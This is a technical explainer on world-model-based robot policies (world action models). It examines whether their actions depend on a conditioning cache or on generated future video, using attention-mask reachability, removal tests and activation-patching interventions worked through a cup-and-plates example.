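# Do world-model-based policies act on their conditioning caches or on the futures they generate?

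## What is a world-model-based policy, and what could its actions depend on?

A robot policy is a program that takes in what a robot currently senses, usually camera images and joint positions, and outputs the robot's next movements. Many recent policies also take a written instruction. A world model predicts how an environment will change. In *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write a policy as $p(a_{t+1:t+k}\mid o_t,l)$, the probability of the next $k$ actions given the current observation $o_t$ and the instruction $l$. They describe a world model as giving the probability of a sequence of future states, given the present state, a sequence of actions and an instruction. In most of the robotics work they survey, the states are video frames and the world model is a video generator.

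A world action model (WAM) is a policy built on a world model and trained to predict both future observations and robot actions. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) chose this name over "video action model" because later systems might predict touch or force instead of images. They contrast WAMs with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network pretrained on still images and text and typically map observations and instructions to actions without predicting how the scene will change.

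*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines a WAM by its coupling of action with prediction at test time, but also includes policies that use video prediction only in training. A robot whose policy is called a WAM may therefore not generate any future when it acts.

That matters for cost, since DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter WAM of Ye and colleagues, needed about 5.7 seconds per decision on one GPU before they optimised it. It also matters for anyone who wants to treat the generated video as a preview of the robot's behaviour. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, give a formula that makes the question precise. For a WAM that generates a future,

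$$p(a\mid o,l)=\int p(a\mid v,o,l)\;p(v\mid o,l)\,dv,$$

where $a$ stands for the coming actions and $v$ for the future frames. One factor produces a future and the other produces actions. The action factor contains the future $v$, but it also contains the observation $o$ and the instruction $l$, and the equation leaves open how much each of them counts. A trained network could ignore $v$ altogether. It could equally ignore $l$ once it has $v$.

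### One decision, from camera image to motion

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with a cup, a red plate and a blue plate, and is told to put the cup on the red plate. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA, a convenient example to follow.

A network called an autoencoder first compresses the camera images into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent. LingBot-VA divides each frame's latent into 192 tokens, each a vector that represents one patch of the image. A text encoder also turns the instruction into vectors.

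These go into a network with two parts, a video expert and an action expert. The video expert, which starts from the pretrained video generator Wan2.2-5B, processes video tokens. The action expert processes tokens that represent robot movements. Both have 30 layers, but the action expert is a quarter as wide and has only about 350 million of the network's 5.3 billion parameters. The two exchange information through attention at every layer.

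The system now generates a future by denoising, which means refining random noise over several steps. In training, the network sees mixtures $x^{(s)}=(1-s)\,\epsilon+s\,x_1$ of noise $\epsilon$ and a real latent $x_1$, and it learns to predict the direction $x_1-\epsilon$ from the noise to the latent. At test time it starts from pure noise at $s=0$ and takes small steps in the predicted direction. LingBot-VA takes three such steps for the next four frames and stops at $s=0.6$, when the latents are still noisy. Li and colleagues added noise to the video history in training so that the action expert could work with noisy latents. The system does not decode these latents into pictures, but if denoising has worked, they encode a rough version of the arm carrying the cup to the red plate.

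The system then draws fresh noise for the action tokens and refines it over ten steps, all the way to $s=1$, while the tokens attend to the unfinished future and to stored features of the history. Each frame has four actions, so the result is an action chunk of sixteen movements. The arm executes them while the camera records, and the system adds the real frames and the executed actions to its stored history. DreamZero also replaces its generated frames with real ones after each chunk. In this basic loop, a generated future can therefore affect later decisions only through the movements it helped to produce.

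Some WAMs, such as DreamZero, refine video and actions together instead of generating the video first. The base design in *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) also does this, starting with noise for both future latents and actions and denoising them together.

### Keys, values and what a cache stores

At each layer, every token yields a query, a key and a value, three vectors that the network computes from the token's current state. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the other token's value flows across. For action tokens the operation is

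$$\tilde X^{a}=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{a}\,[K^{v};K^{a}]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+M\right)[V^{v};V^{a}].$$

The superscript $a$ marks action tokens and $v$ video tokens, the semicolon joins two lists end to end, and $d$ is the length of a key. The mask $M$ blocks attention between chosen pairs of tokens, and these pairs vary considerably between designs. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so each action token receives a weighted average of values, some from its own expert and some from the video expert. *Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this joined form in a WAM, and *VLAFlow* (2026) uses the same operation in a VLA, where the stored keys and values come from a vision-language model. Anything an action token takes from the video expert through this operation must pass through $K^v$ and $V^v$.

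Some of those keys and values need computing only once. Each is the token's state multiplied by a matrix that is fixed after training, so it changes only if the state does. The state depends on the token's own input and on the tokens it attended to in lower layers. While the policy works out one action chunk, the camera image stays the same but the noisy future frames and noisy actions change. If the mask stops camera tokens from attending to anything noisy, their keys and values are identical at every denoising step, and the system can store them. *SUAVE* (2026), which describes a combined video and action model, gives this reasoning for the cache, which the model fills once per chunk.

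The argument fails without such a mask. In *Efficient-WAM* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the tokens of the current image, the future video and the actions all attend to one another, so even the current image tokens' keys and values change during denoising. The fast version runs both experts for two steps, updating the stored video keys and values each time. For the remaining eight steps, it updates only the actions, which attend to the keys and values stored at the second step. These include features of a generated future. The term "cache" describes only how features are stored, so one has to check what each cache contains.

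### Three places the keys and values can come from

The conditioning cache holds keys and values computed from what the policy is given: the current observation, the instruction and, in some systems, the history. Fast-WAM (Yuan et al.) uses nothing else from its video expert. At test time, it keeps only the current frame's tokens and runs them through the video expert once, so its actions have no future tokens to attend to. *Trace-WAM* (2026) is trained on both future video and the 3D motion of points in the scene, but it also drops future prediction when the robot acts.

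The generated future consists of the frames, or their latents, that the model produces at test time before or alongside the action. This future may be only partly generated, as in LingBot-VA.

One-pass future features are an intermediate case. ForeWAM, the system in *Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), appends slots of pure noise where future frames would go, runs the video model once, and keeps the keys and values of both the current frame and the slots. It never turns the slots into frames. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) similarly makes one pass over noise, then reuses the stored result for ten action steps. The rationale, which Zhao and colleagues give for Faster-WAM, is that a network cannot estimate which way to denoise a future without modeling how the scene might plausibly move, so its internal activations may already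 contain useful cues. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the design does not guarantee it, because the slots receive no observed future and a network might use the extra positions for computation that has little to do with forecasting.

| Source of the video keys and values | Computed from | Work for the video expert | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning cache | Current frame, instruction, sometimes history | One pass | Fast-WAM |
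| Generated future | The same inputs plus future latents that lose their noise step by step | Repeated at each video step | LingBot-VA, DreamZero |
| One-pass future features | The same inputs plus pure noise at future positions | One pass | ForeWAM, Faster-WAM |

In most WAMs with joined experts, the action expert reads the generated future through keys and values, just as it reads the camera image, and no video of the future is produced during control. In *DIDO* (2026), for example, the action expert attends to the video model's representations of the input image and of the future, without decoding them into frames and re-encoding them. The exceptions are two-stage systems of the kind that Zhang and colleagues call imagine-then-execute, in which a separate module works out the movements that would lead to a generated frame. In the other systems, the cache and the generated future are different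 sources of keys and values.

All the sources also start from the same camera images and history, so a generated future contains no new measurement of the table. It adds computation and, where several futures are possible, a random draw. Showing that the future contains relevant information is therefore not enough, and an experiment has to identify the route by which the influence reaches the action.

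### The cup and the two plates

When the instruction and the generated future agree, every answer predicts the same motion. Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on "put the cup on the coaster", a task much like the running example, but success at such a task cannot show what the actions depended on. A useful test would make the instruction and the generated future disagree, for example by changing the instruction to the blue plate while the future still shows the cup arriving on the red one.

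If the actions depend on the generated future, the arm goes to the red plate. If they depend on the conditioning cache, which the system has recomputed for the new instruction, it goes to the blue plate. If they depend on both, the arm could take a hesitant path between the plates or go to different plates in different trials. A policy that uses one-pass features has no generated future to hold constant. Its arm should go to the blue plate if the system recomputes the features under the new instruction, and to the red plate if it keeps the old ones.

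The published equations imply different outcomes in this case. Ye and colleagues split their policy into a video predictor, which receives the instruction, and an inverse-dynamics part, which infers actions from past and future frames and the robot's own state, but not from the instruction. On a literal reading, the cup therefore goes to the red plate. LingBot-VA's formula for decoding actions also omits the instruction. Yuan and colleagues' integral keeps it in the action factor, so the cup could go to the blue plate. But the equations are weak evidence of how the networks behave, because both DreamZero and LingBot-VA supply the instruction while they denoise actions. Training could have made the actions depend on either the instruction or the predicted frames.

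Even a clear result would need careful interpretation in Fast-WAM, because the action tokens attend to the instruction both directly and through camera tokens that have attended to it. If the arm goes to the blue plate, it may have got the destination directly from the text and only the plate's position from the camera tokens. Both routes count as conditioning, but only the one through the camera tokens uses the image's keys and values. Efficient-WAM avoids this ambiguity because the instruction enters only through the video expert.

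The phrase "the future did not change" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the future latents or to the future tokens' keys and values. If an experimenter holds the latents fixed and runs the video expert again under the new instruction, the keys and values would still change, because the future tokens attend to the text too. The arm might then go to the blue plate while drawing only on future positions. Holding the keys and values themselves fixed rules this out. This is one reason it matters exactly which internal state an experiment swaps or overrides.

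### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of simulated tasks, scored by success rate (the share of trials in which the robot completes the task).

- LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, which cover spatial arrangement, objects, goals and longer sequences, with 500 demonstrations per suite in the standard set-up.
- LIBERO-Plus alters LIBERO in seven ways (object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, wording of the instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise), and researchers use it to test policies trained on the original.
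- RoboTwin 2.0 has about 50 tasks for two arms, in clean and randomised scenes.
- The RoboCasa family includes RoboCasa itself and RoboCasa-GR1, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, describe as 24 tabletop tasks for a GR-1 humanoid with two dexterous hands.

LIBERO-Plus is the main out-of-distribution test here, meaning that its conditions differ from the training data. RoboTwin's randomised setting is usually not out-of-distribution. Yuan and colleagues trained on 25,000 demonstrations from randomised scenes and 2,500 from clean ones, as did Li and colleagues with LingBot-VA, so a good score in that setting is weak evidence of how a policy handles conditions it has never met.

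## What can the action part read in each design?

We can answer part of the question from the attention mask, without running a robot. The mask sets which tokens an action token can attend to, and at test time an action cannot depend on a token if information has no path from that token to the action.

The path need not be direct. Suppose a mask stops action tokens from attending to future video, but lets the camera image's tokens attend to it. In one layer the camera tokens take in values from the future tokens, and in the next layer the action tokens take in values from the camera tokens. The future has then reached the actions anyway. To check for such detours, write $R_{ij}=1$ if tokens of group $i$ may attend to tokens of group $j$, and $R_{ij}=0$ if they may not. In a network with $L$ layers, attention can carry information from group $j$ to group $i$ only if

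$$\big[(I+R)^{L}\big]_{ij}>0.$$

The identity matrix $I$ is there because each token also keeps its own state from layer to layer. LingBot-VA has 30 layers and only a handful of token groups, so any chain that its mask permits fits within those layers. Repeating the calculation over many denoising steps cannot connect groups that the mask leaves unconnected.

A block is also exact. The mask adds minus infinity to the blocked scores, which the softmax turns into weights of zero, so the action tokens get the same result as if the blocked tokens did not exist.

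This reasoning assumes that only attention mixes tokens, which is not true of every network. In *UniW(A)M* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each layer contains several specialised sub-networks, and a router sets how much each one contributes using an average over a group of tokens. An average over video and action tokens together would carry information past any attention mask. *UniW(A)M* averages over both together only in the mode where video and actions may attend to each other anyway, and averages over each separately in the other modes.

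Their network is a useful reference because it can run as four kinds of WAM, or as a pure world model that predicts video from given actions. Each training step uses one of these five modes, and each mode has its own mask. The mask does not determine the order in which video and actions are generated, though. If the actions may read the video, a system could finish the video first, so that the actions read a finished future, or refine both at once, so that they read a noisy one.

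### Who reads whom

*GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the future video read the actions but not the reverse. *AIM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the action part future information only through a predicted map of where the robot should interact with the scene.

In the table, "conditioning" means everything the policy is given. Every group also reads itself, and the actions can read the instruction directly in every design except AIM.

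| Design | Future video reads | Actions read | Route from future video to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video first, then action (*SUAVE*) | Conditioning | Conditioning, finished future | Direct |
| Joint denoising (DreamZero) | Conditioning, current actions | Conditioning, unfinished future | Direct, and actions also reach the video |
| Causal interleaving (LingBot-VA) | Observed frames, past actions | Observed frames, past actions, predicted frames | Direct |
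| Video reads actions (GigaWorld-Policy) | Current image, robot state, current actions | Current image, robot state | None |
| Future video in training only (Fast-WAM) | Current image, during training | Current image | None |
| Predicted spatial map (AIM) | Current and past images, past actions, instruction | Current image, past actions, map | Only through the map's tokens |

### Video first, then action

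Write $c$ for the conditioning, $v$ for the future latents, $a$ for the actions, $\epsilon_v$ for the noise from which the future starts, and $k$ for the denoising step of the actions. A video-first design computes

$$v^{*}=G(c,\epsilon_v),\qquad a_{k+1}=f(c,v^{*},a_k).$$

Since $G$ takes $c$ as an input, the camera image and the instruction can each affect the actions both directly and through the generated future. If a new instruction sends the arm to the blue plate, either route could have caused the change. Only the noise $\epsilon_v$ affects the actions solely through the future.

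*SUAVE* is a simple case because it puts everything in one sequence: a block for the instruction, a block of 256 tokens for each video frame, and a final block for the action chunk. Each token can attend to any token in its own block or an earlier one, so the actions can read the imagined frames but the frames cannot read the actions. This mask allows the actions to depend on the imagined future, and *SUAVE* concludes from it that they do. However, a network could still rely mainly on the instruction and the observed frames, which the action block can also read.

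*VLAFlow*, which predicts future latents inside a VLA, lets the actions attend to those latents but doesn't let the latents attend to the actions. The reason for this restriction also applies to stopping the video from reading the actions. During training, the sequence includes the recorded actions in noisy form. If the future latents could attend to them, the network could infer the future from the demonstrator's movements and learn less about predicting it from the scene.

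In *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models*, the future and action tokens attend to each other during pre-training. In post-training, a one-way mask stops the future tokens from attending to the action tokens but still lets the action tokens attend to the video. The system can therefore reuse one pass over the video for every action step.

Two-stage systems support a stronger conclusion. Zhang and colleagues write the second stage of an imagine-then-execute system as $q(a_{t:t+H-1}\mid o_t,\hat o_{t+1:t+H})$, where $\hat o$ stands for the predicted frames and the instruction is not an input. If the action module never receives the text, and changing the instruction makes the robot put the cup on a different plate, then the instruction must have influenced the action through the predicted frames.

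### Video and action together

Joint designs refine both at once:

$$v_{k+1}=g(c,v_k,a_k),\qquad a_{k+1}=f(c,v_k,a_k).$$

PatchWAM, the system in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), has a typical attention mask. Its sequence starts with a clean prefix that holds the conditioning, followed by a noisy block of future-frame and action tokens. Prefix tokens attend only to the prefix, so their keys and values contain nothing from the future. Tokens in the noisy block attend to the prefix and to everything in the block. In Efficient-WAM, the current image's keys and values do contain some information about the future, so an experimenter who swaps them also swaps that information.

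The new element is a loop. The future at step $k+1$ depends on the actions at step $k$, which depended on the future at step $k-1$. Xu and colleagues call the video half of their joint mode action-free video prediction, then add that its tokens can still absorb information from the evolving actions. They also warn against reading an order of computation into the usual formula. By the chain rule of probability,

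$$p(v,a\mid c)=p(v\mid c)\,p(a\mid c,v)=p(a\mid c)\,p(v\mid c,a).$$

Both factorisations hold for any joint distribution. The first resembles a system that generates a future and then chooses an action based on it, and the second resembles a system that chooses an action and then predicts its consequences. A jointly denoised model could be closer to either.

In the cup example, suppose a joint model generates a future in which the arm reaches the red plate, and the arm then reaches it. The video tokens may have influenced the action tokens, or the action tokens may have settled on the red plate in the first few steps and influenced the video tokens. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence about the direction of influence, and weaker than in a video-first design, where the actions cannot influence the video.

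Some designs are easy to misclassify. Tang and colleagues class DreamZero as joint because it denoises video and actions together within each chunk, although its chunk-by-chunk process might suggest a causal sequence. *ZimaBlue* (2026) has two networks. The slow one denoises future video and actions jointly, with each group attending to the other. The fast one resembles Fast-WAM in predicting actions without future-video tokens of its own, but its actions also attend to a read-only cache of the slow network's video keys and values. Whether those actions can read a future depends on which positions the cache covers.

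### LingBot-VA's causal sequence

Li and colleagues place frames and actions in a single sequence in time order. With $z$ for frame latents and $K$ for the number of frames in a chunk, they write the two steps as

$$\hat z_{t+1:t+K}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_{\le t},a_{<t}),\qquad a_{t:t+K-1}\sim g(\cdot\mid \hat z_{t+1:t+K},z_{\le t},a_{<t}).$$

Within a chunk, this is a video-first design. The sequence adds history, so the predicted future and the new actions can both read every earlier frame and action in the cache. The past actions matter because they often record the arm's absolute position. This information reaches the new actions directly and through the predicted frames. The new actions do not influence the future that the system has just predicted.

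The training mask orders the tokens as frame 0, frame 1, the actions between them, frame 2, the next actions, and so on, so each group of actions comes after the frame it leads to. A noisy token may attend to the clean tokens before it and to its own noisy group.

In training, the "clean" next frame is the recorded one, and half of the time Li and colleagues mix noise into it, keeping between 50% and 100% of the signal. At test time, the action expert reads the network's own unfinished prediction instead. The recorded frame shows where the demonstrator's arm went, so training encourages the network to use this path. But at test time the path can carry errors that the training frames never contained.

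Designs also differ in how much of the future each action can read. Tang and colleagues built a simplified version of the interleaved design, in which the time order limits which frames an action can attend to. They also trained a variant in which every group of actions could read all the predicted frames, while the frames remained causally ordered. The variant had a higher success rate on LIBERO-Plus, 79.84% compared with 77.33%. This gap is small and comes from two separately trained networks, so it is at most a hint that letting actions read more frames helps. The result does suggest that the interleaved design's success does not come from strictly ordering the actions among the frames.

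### Video that reads the actions

GigaWorld-Policy reverses the usual direction:

$$a_{k+1}=f(c,a_k),\qquad v_{k+1}=g(c,v_k,a_k).$$

This design has no separate action expert. All tokens pass through one stack of layers with shared query, key and value matrices, so only the attention mask separates the groups of tokens. The tokens of the current image and the robot's state attend to each other. Action tokens attend to those two groups and to themselves. Future-video tokens attend to all of these. The instruction enters through a separate cross-attention step.

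Information from the future video cannot reach the actions through any number of layers, because the action tokens attend only to tokens that cannot attend to that video. The system can still generate a video when the robot acts, and the video can depend on the chosen actions, but editing it to show the other plate could not change the arm's movement. Ye, Wang and colleagues wanted this property because they argue that in joint and video-first designs, mistakes in the predicted video spread to the actions and can add up over a long task. *SV-WAM* (2026) applies the same kind of mask to driving, where the action tokens attend to the car's own state and to reference video.

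During training, the recorded future can still shape the network's weights, even though no future token enters the calculation of an action. Training passes error signals backwards through the network, from the tokens that read to the tokens they read. Because the future-video tokens read the action tokens, errors in the predicted video can adjust the calculations that produce the action tokens' keys and values. These errors also adjust the layers that all tokens share, which is the route that *SV-WAM* emphasises.

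### Future video only in training

Fast-WAM blocks attention in both directions between future-video tokens and action tokens. During training, each group attends only to itself and the first frame. First-frame tokens attend only to one another, because otherwise information about the future would reach the actions through the first frame, as described above.

Because of this rule, removing the future tokens at test time does not change how the model computes its actions. *MobileWAM* (2026), which uses the same mask for a mobile robot, states that the representation of the current observation is identical in training and in deployment. If a jointly trained model's actions had always been able to attend to the future tokens, deleting those tokens at test time would give the model an unfamiliar input, and any drop in performance could reflect that as much as the loss of foresight.

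*MobileWAM* also has a module that predicts several steps ahead from the video network's features. Training this module updates the layers whose keys and values the action tokens read, and the system deletes the module before the robot acts. *MT-WAM* (2026) differs by adding motion tokens that the actions may read and that training fills with information about coming changes. A design that generates no future video can therefore still let the actions read more than features of the present.

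Two designs can have the same attention mask at test time and still give the actions different content to read. In two of the modes in *UniW(A)M*, one trained like GigaWorld-Policy and the other like Fast-WAM, the actions attend only to observed context when the robot moves. Only the second mode also sends the initial frame through a sub-network that specialises in video prediction, so the two modes cache different keys and values.

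Xu and colleagues also gave the same system a selector that picks one of the four WAM modes for each chunk of 24 actions, so the action part might read a generated future for one chunk and none for the next. When the mode changes, the system clears its caches and rebuilds them from the latest camera frame. Otherwise, the old keys and values could carry features from a mode that generates video into one that is supposed to work without it.

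### AIM's spatial map

Fan and colleagues start from a complaint about future frames: most of what they contain is appearance, which has little to do with the next movement. AIM therefore predicts a second image alongside each future frame. This value map highlights the regions where the robot should interact. With $o$ for observed images, $\ell$ for the instruction, $m$ for the map and $v$, $a$ as before, the three groups may read

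$$\begin{aligned}
\text{video:}&\quad o_t,\;o_{<t},\;a_{<t},\;\ell,\;v\\
\text{map:}&\quad o_t,\;o_{<t},\;v,\;m\\
\text{actions:}&\quad o_t,\;a_{<t},\;m,\;a.
\end{aligned}$$

In AIM, the action tokens cannot read the future video directly, but they can depend on it through the map tokens. The map tokens read the future video in one layer, and the action tokens read the map tokens in the next. Information from the past images, which the action tokens also cannot read directly, reaches them the same way.

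The mask restricts which tokens the action tokens can read, but a map token can hold more than the finished map. At every layer, the action tokens take keys and values from the map tokens' internal state just after that state has taken in values from the future video, and the mask doesn't limit the state to what the finished map will show. The map tokens also have room for more information because AIM compresses maps and camera frames into the same format with the same autoencoder. It would be safer to say that future information passes through the map's tokens than through the map itself.

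It is less clear how the instruction reaches the actions. AIM feeds the text only into the video model, from which it can pass through the future video and then the map to the actions. If the current frame's tokens also receive the text, as they do in Fast-WAM, it can take a shorter route through the current frame to the actions, without involving any future. Fan and colleagues write that the action head gets the task's meaning through the "shared world and value representations", which is compatible with both routes. To test for the shorter route in the cup example, an experimenter could change the instruction to the blue plate but hold the map tokens' keys and values fixed. If only the longer route exists, the new instruction cannot reach the actions and the arm should still go to the red plate. If the shorter route also exists, the arm might go to either plate.

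### Deleting the predictor in BeyondEgo

A claim that a mask blocks the action part from reading something can be false if the program has a bug. *BeyondEgo* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such a claim on the running system. The model is a VLA for a humanoid robot that uses a head camera and an external camera, and it does not generate video. During training, a module of 19.2 million parameters, the foresight expert, predicts how a fixed image encoder will represent both views 0.6 seconds later. The same training adjusts a small adapter, which modifies the features that the action expert reads. When the robot acts, the system keeps the adapter but not the foresight expert.

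Yang and colleagues ran three tests.

- They tampered with the prediction targets, either by shuffling the future frames between examples and rescaling them or by leaving them out.
- They deleted the foresight expert from the model.
- They removed its weights from the saved file and loaded the rest into the deployment program, which never builds that module. No parameter was missing and none was left over.

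In the first two tests, the action chunks matched the originals bit for bit. This comparison requires fixed noise, because otherwise even two ordinary runs give different actions, and that variation could hide a small influence.

The deletion is decisive, whereas shuffling shows only that those particular changes to the targets did not affect the actions. If the program produces the same actions without the module, no step in the calculation can be using the module's output at test time. Yang and colleagues report that the action branch of ω-0, a related humanoid system, still attends to the future-prediction queries when the robot acts. If that description is right, the result would have been different for ω-0.

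The test doesn't measure how the foresight expert affected training, because it compares a trained policy with the same policy minus one module. Any effect the foresight expert had on the weights of the adapter or the action expert is present in both versions, so it cancels out. The prediction error doesn't update the action expert's weights directly, but they were trained on features that the error had changed.

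In BeyondEgo, Yang and colleagues ran the removal tests on three policies that differed in what the foresight expert had to predict, and all three passed. They also tried each policy on 40 altered scenes of one task, in which the robot backs out of a corridor and turns towards a table. The policy trained to predict both views succeeded in 31 scenes, and the one trained to predict only the head camera's view succeeded in 24. The third, trained to predict both views in a different encoder's features, succeeded in 25. A policy with neither foresight nor the adapter succeeded in 27.

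Chance in training probably does not explain all of this. When Yang and colleagues trained the best version with three different random seeds, it succeeded in 30 to 33 scenes in every evaluation. They did not report repeats for the other versions, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, policies with equally removable predictors can behave differently because of what those predictors were trained to predict.

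The same reasoning applies to Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy. Their masks imply that redrawing the video noise $\epsilon_v$, with the action noise fixed, would leave the actions unchanged. That result would not show that video prediction was useless to either policy.

### A permitted path may go unused

When the actions can read the future, an exact-match test reveals very little about how much they depend on it. Every permitted token has an attention weight above zero, so almost any change to the future will alter the actions, if only in the last digits. A policy that follows its predicted video closely and one that practically ignores it would both fail the test.

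The action part may be able to read the generated future and still ignore it. The weights on the future tokens may be tiny, or later layers may discard what those tokens contribute. In most designs the actions can also get what they need directly from the camera image. Tang and colleagues found that, in policies whose actions could read the generated future, heavily corrupting its content changed the predicted actions by less than 1%, although reversing its order had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues raise a related worry that the internal features some policies read from a video model might be useful only because they correlate with the task, not because they contain information about the future.

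Training can encourage a network to use a path without guaranteeing that it does. In a second stage of training, AIM freezes its video and map predictions and rewards the action head when the planned contact point falls on a highlighted region of the map. Reading the map is the obvious way to earn that reward, but the action head also receives the current image and could learn to find the right place to grip without the map if that place is visible in the image. Two networks with the same mask could therefore differ in how much they use the map, because the mask determines only what the actions can read, and its actual use depends on the trained weights.

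## How can behaviour be attributed to one input rather than another?

To find out which inputs a trained policy uses, an experimenter has to change one of them inside that policy and leave the others alone. If a policy that can read its generated future succeeds more often than a separately trained one that cannot, the difference may come from the different weights the two networks learned in training. Tang and colleagues give this reason for following their comparison of separately trained policies with interventions inside single policies.

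The main technique for attributing behaviour to one input is activation patching, which comes from research on language models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as saving a network's activations in one run and using them to overwrite the same activations in a run on a different input. This can only trace the difference between the two inputs. In the paper's example, swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" shows where the network handles the landmark, while swapping with an Italian version of the first sentence shows where it handles the language. If a robot is told to put a cup on one plate in the first run and on a different plate in the second, patching can trace the destination but not how the policy finds the cup, because it does that in both runs.

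### Four runs

Suppose the robot with the cup runs twice from the same camera image, with an instruction that names the red plate in run A and the blue plate in run B. The experimenter saves both the conditioning cache and the keys and values of the generated future from each run. In two hybrid runs, the action part then reads the cache from one run and the future from the other. Let $a_{XY}$ be the action that results from the cache of run $X$ and the future of run $Y$. The original runs give $a_{AA}$ and $a_{BB}$, and the hybrids give $a_{BA}$ (new cache, old future) and $a_{AB}$ (old cache, new future).

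As in the BeyondEgo tests, all runs must share their sampling noise, which here means the starting noise for the future and the starting noise for the actions. Swapping run A's cache into run A itself is also a useful check, because any change in the action means the code has a fault.

Injection puts a state from the changed run B into the original run A. The injection share is the part of the action difference that this reproduces:

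$$I_c=\frac{a_{BA}-a_{AA}}{a_{BB}-a_{AA}},\qquad I_f=\frac{a_{AB}-a_{AA}}{a_{BB}-a_{AA}}.$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the cache and $f$ for the future. Restoration puts an original state back into run B, and the restoration share is the part of the difference that this removes:

$$R_c=\frac{a_{BB}-a_{AB}}{a_{BB}-a_{AA}},\qquad R_f=\frac{a_{BB}-a_{BA}}{a_{BB}-a_{AA}}.$$

These formulas treat the action as a single number. For an action chunk, which is a list of numbers, we can measure how far the hybrid moves along the straight line from run A's actions to run B's. With $D=a_{BB}-a_{AA}$, the injection share of the cache becomes $(a_{BA}-a_{AA})\cdot D/\lVert D\rVert^{2}$. This measure ignores movement away from the line, so an arm that misses both plates by a wide margin could still score 50%. The shares also become erratic when both runs produce nearly the same action, because $D$ is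 close to zero.

### Two hybrids, two measurements

Restoring the cache in run B gives the action part cache A and future B. Injecting the future into run A also gives it cache A and future B. These are the same run, and the same holds for restoring the future and injecting the cache. It follows that

$$R_c=1-I_f,\qquad R_f=1-I_c.$$

The four shares therefore come from only two measurements. The cache's restoration share and the future's injection share sum to one, so a high value for the first does not corroborate a low value for the second.

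The identity holds only if the cache and the future are the only carriers, meaning that no other route takes the difference between the runs to the actions. In most designs the action tokens also read the instruction's text directly. Call the text $t$. Restoring the cache in run B leaves the blue-plate text in place, while injecting the future into run A leaves the red-plate text, so the two runs are no longer the same. In this case

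$$R_c+I_f=1-\frac{a(c_A,f_B,t_B)-a(c_A,f_B,t_A)}{a_{BB}-a_{AA}}.$$

If the results of the two tests don't sum to one, some third route is carrying part of the difference, so both tests are worth running when the network's wiring is uncertain. An experimenter who always moves the text together with the cache cannot tell which of them gave the arm its destination.

### When the shares disagree

Suppose the action is the number of centimetres the gripper moves towards the blue plate. Let $c$ and $f$ be 0 in run A and 1 in run B, and suppose the policy has learned

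$$a=6c+2f+2cf.$$

Run A produces an action of 0 and run B produces an action of 10. Injecting run B's cache into run A raises the action to 6, which reproduces 60% of the difference. Injecting run B's future instead raises it to 2, or 20%. Restoring run A's cache in run B lowers the action from 10 to 2, which removes 80% of the difference. Restoring run A's future instead lowers it to 6, which removes 40%.

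The cache accounts for 60% of the behaviour when measured by injection and 80% when measured by restoration, and both figures are correct. They differ by the term $2cf$, which contributes only when the cache and the future have both changed. Injecting one input leaves the other at its original value, so neither injection share includes the term, and the two add up to 80%. Restoring either input removes the term, so both restoration shares include it, and they add up to 120%.

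Suppose the policy has instead learned $a=10\max(c,f)$. Either input alone moves the gripper the full 10 centimetres, so injecting either one reproduces 100% of the difference, and restoring either one removes none of it. Someone who ran only restorations would conclude that neither input mattered.

| Learned rule | Run A | New cache, old future | Old cache, new future | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
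| $6c+2f+2cf$ | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| $10\max(c,f)$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $10cf$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last row shows the opposite case, where the gripper moves only if both inputs have changed. Injecting either input alone reproduces none of the movement, and restoring either one alone removes all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two patterns as OR and AND gates. The pattern also depends on which run the experimenter calls the original. If the experimenter swaps the labels A and B, a policy that follows the maximum rule gives the shares of an AND gate. The actions in all four runs are therefore more informative than any one percentage.

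Language models also show redundancy like that of the maximum rule. Heimersheim and Nanda report that when researchers disable some attention heads, backup heads that normally have little effect partly replace them. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disabling the head showed only about 30% of its usual contribution. Similar redundancy is plausible in a WAM, because the cache and the future both derive from the same instruction and either could specify the plate.

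The cache and the generated future are likely to interact even if neither acts as a backup for the other. If the swapped-in future's keys match an action token's query better than the original's did, the cache tokens lose attention weight, because the weights sum to one. Swapping the future can therefore change how much the actions draw on an unchanged cache.

### Keeping the old future after a cache swap

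The most serious error is to swap the cache and then let the policy run as usual. The future tokens also read the cache, so the policy generates a new future. With $G$ again for the generator of the future and $\epsilon_v$ for its noise, the resulting action is

$$a\big(c_B,\;G(c_B,\epsilon_v)\big)=a(c_B,f_B)=a_{BB}.$$

This is run B, and it gives the cache an injection share of 100% whatever the policy has learned. With the rule $6c+2f+2cf$, the share rises from 60% to 100% because everything the future contributed is attributed to the cache. The error is larger for a policy that follows its future completely, with $a=10f$. The correct shares are 0% for the cache and 100% for the future, but the faulty experiment would attribute the action entirely to the cache.

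In a video-first design, the remedy is to generate the future under run A, store its keys and values, and swap the conditioning cache only when the system starts to refine the actions. In a joint design, the future is still changing while the system refines the actions, so the experimenter has to record the future's keys and values at every denoising step of run A and play them back at the same steps of the hybrid run. This also stops the hybrid's actions from influencing the future, so the experiment measures how the future affects the actions but not the reverse.

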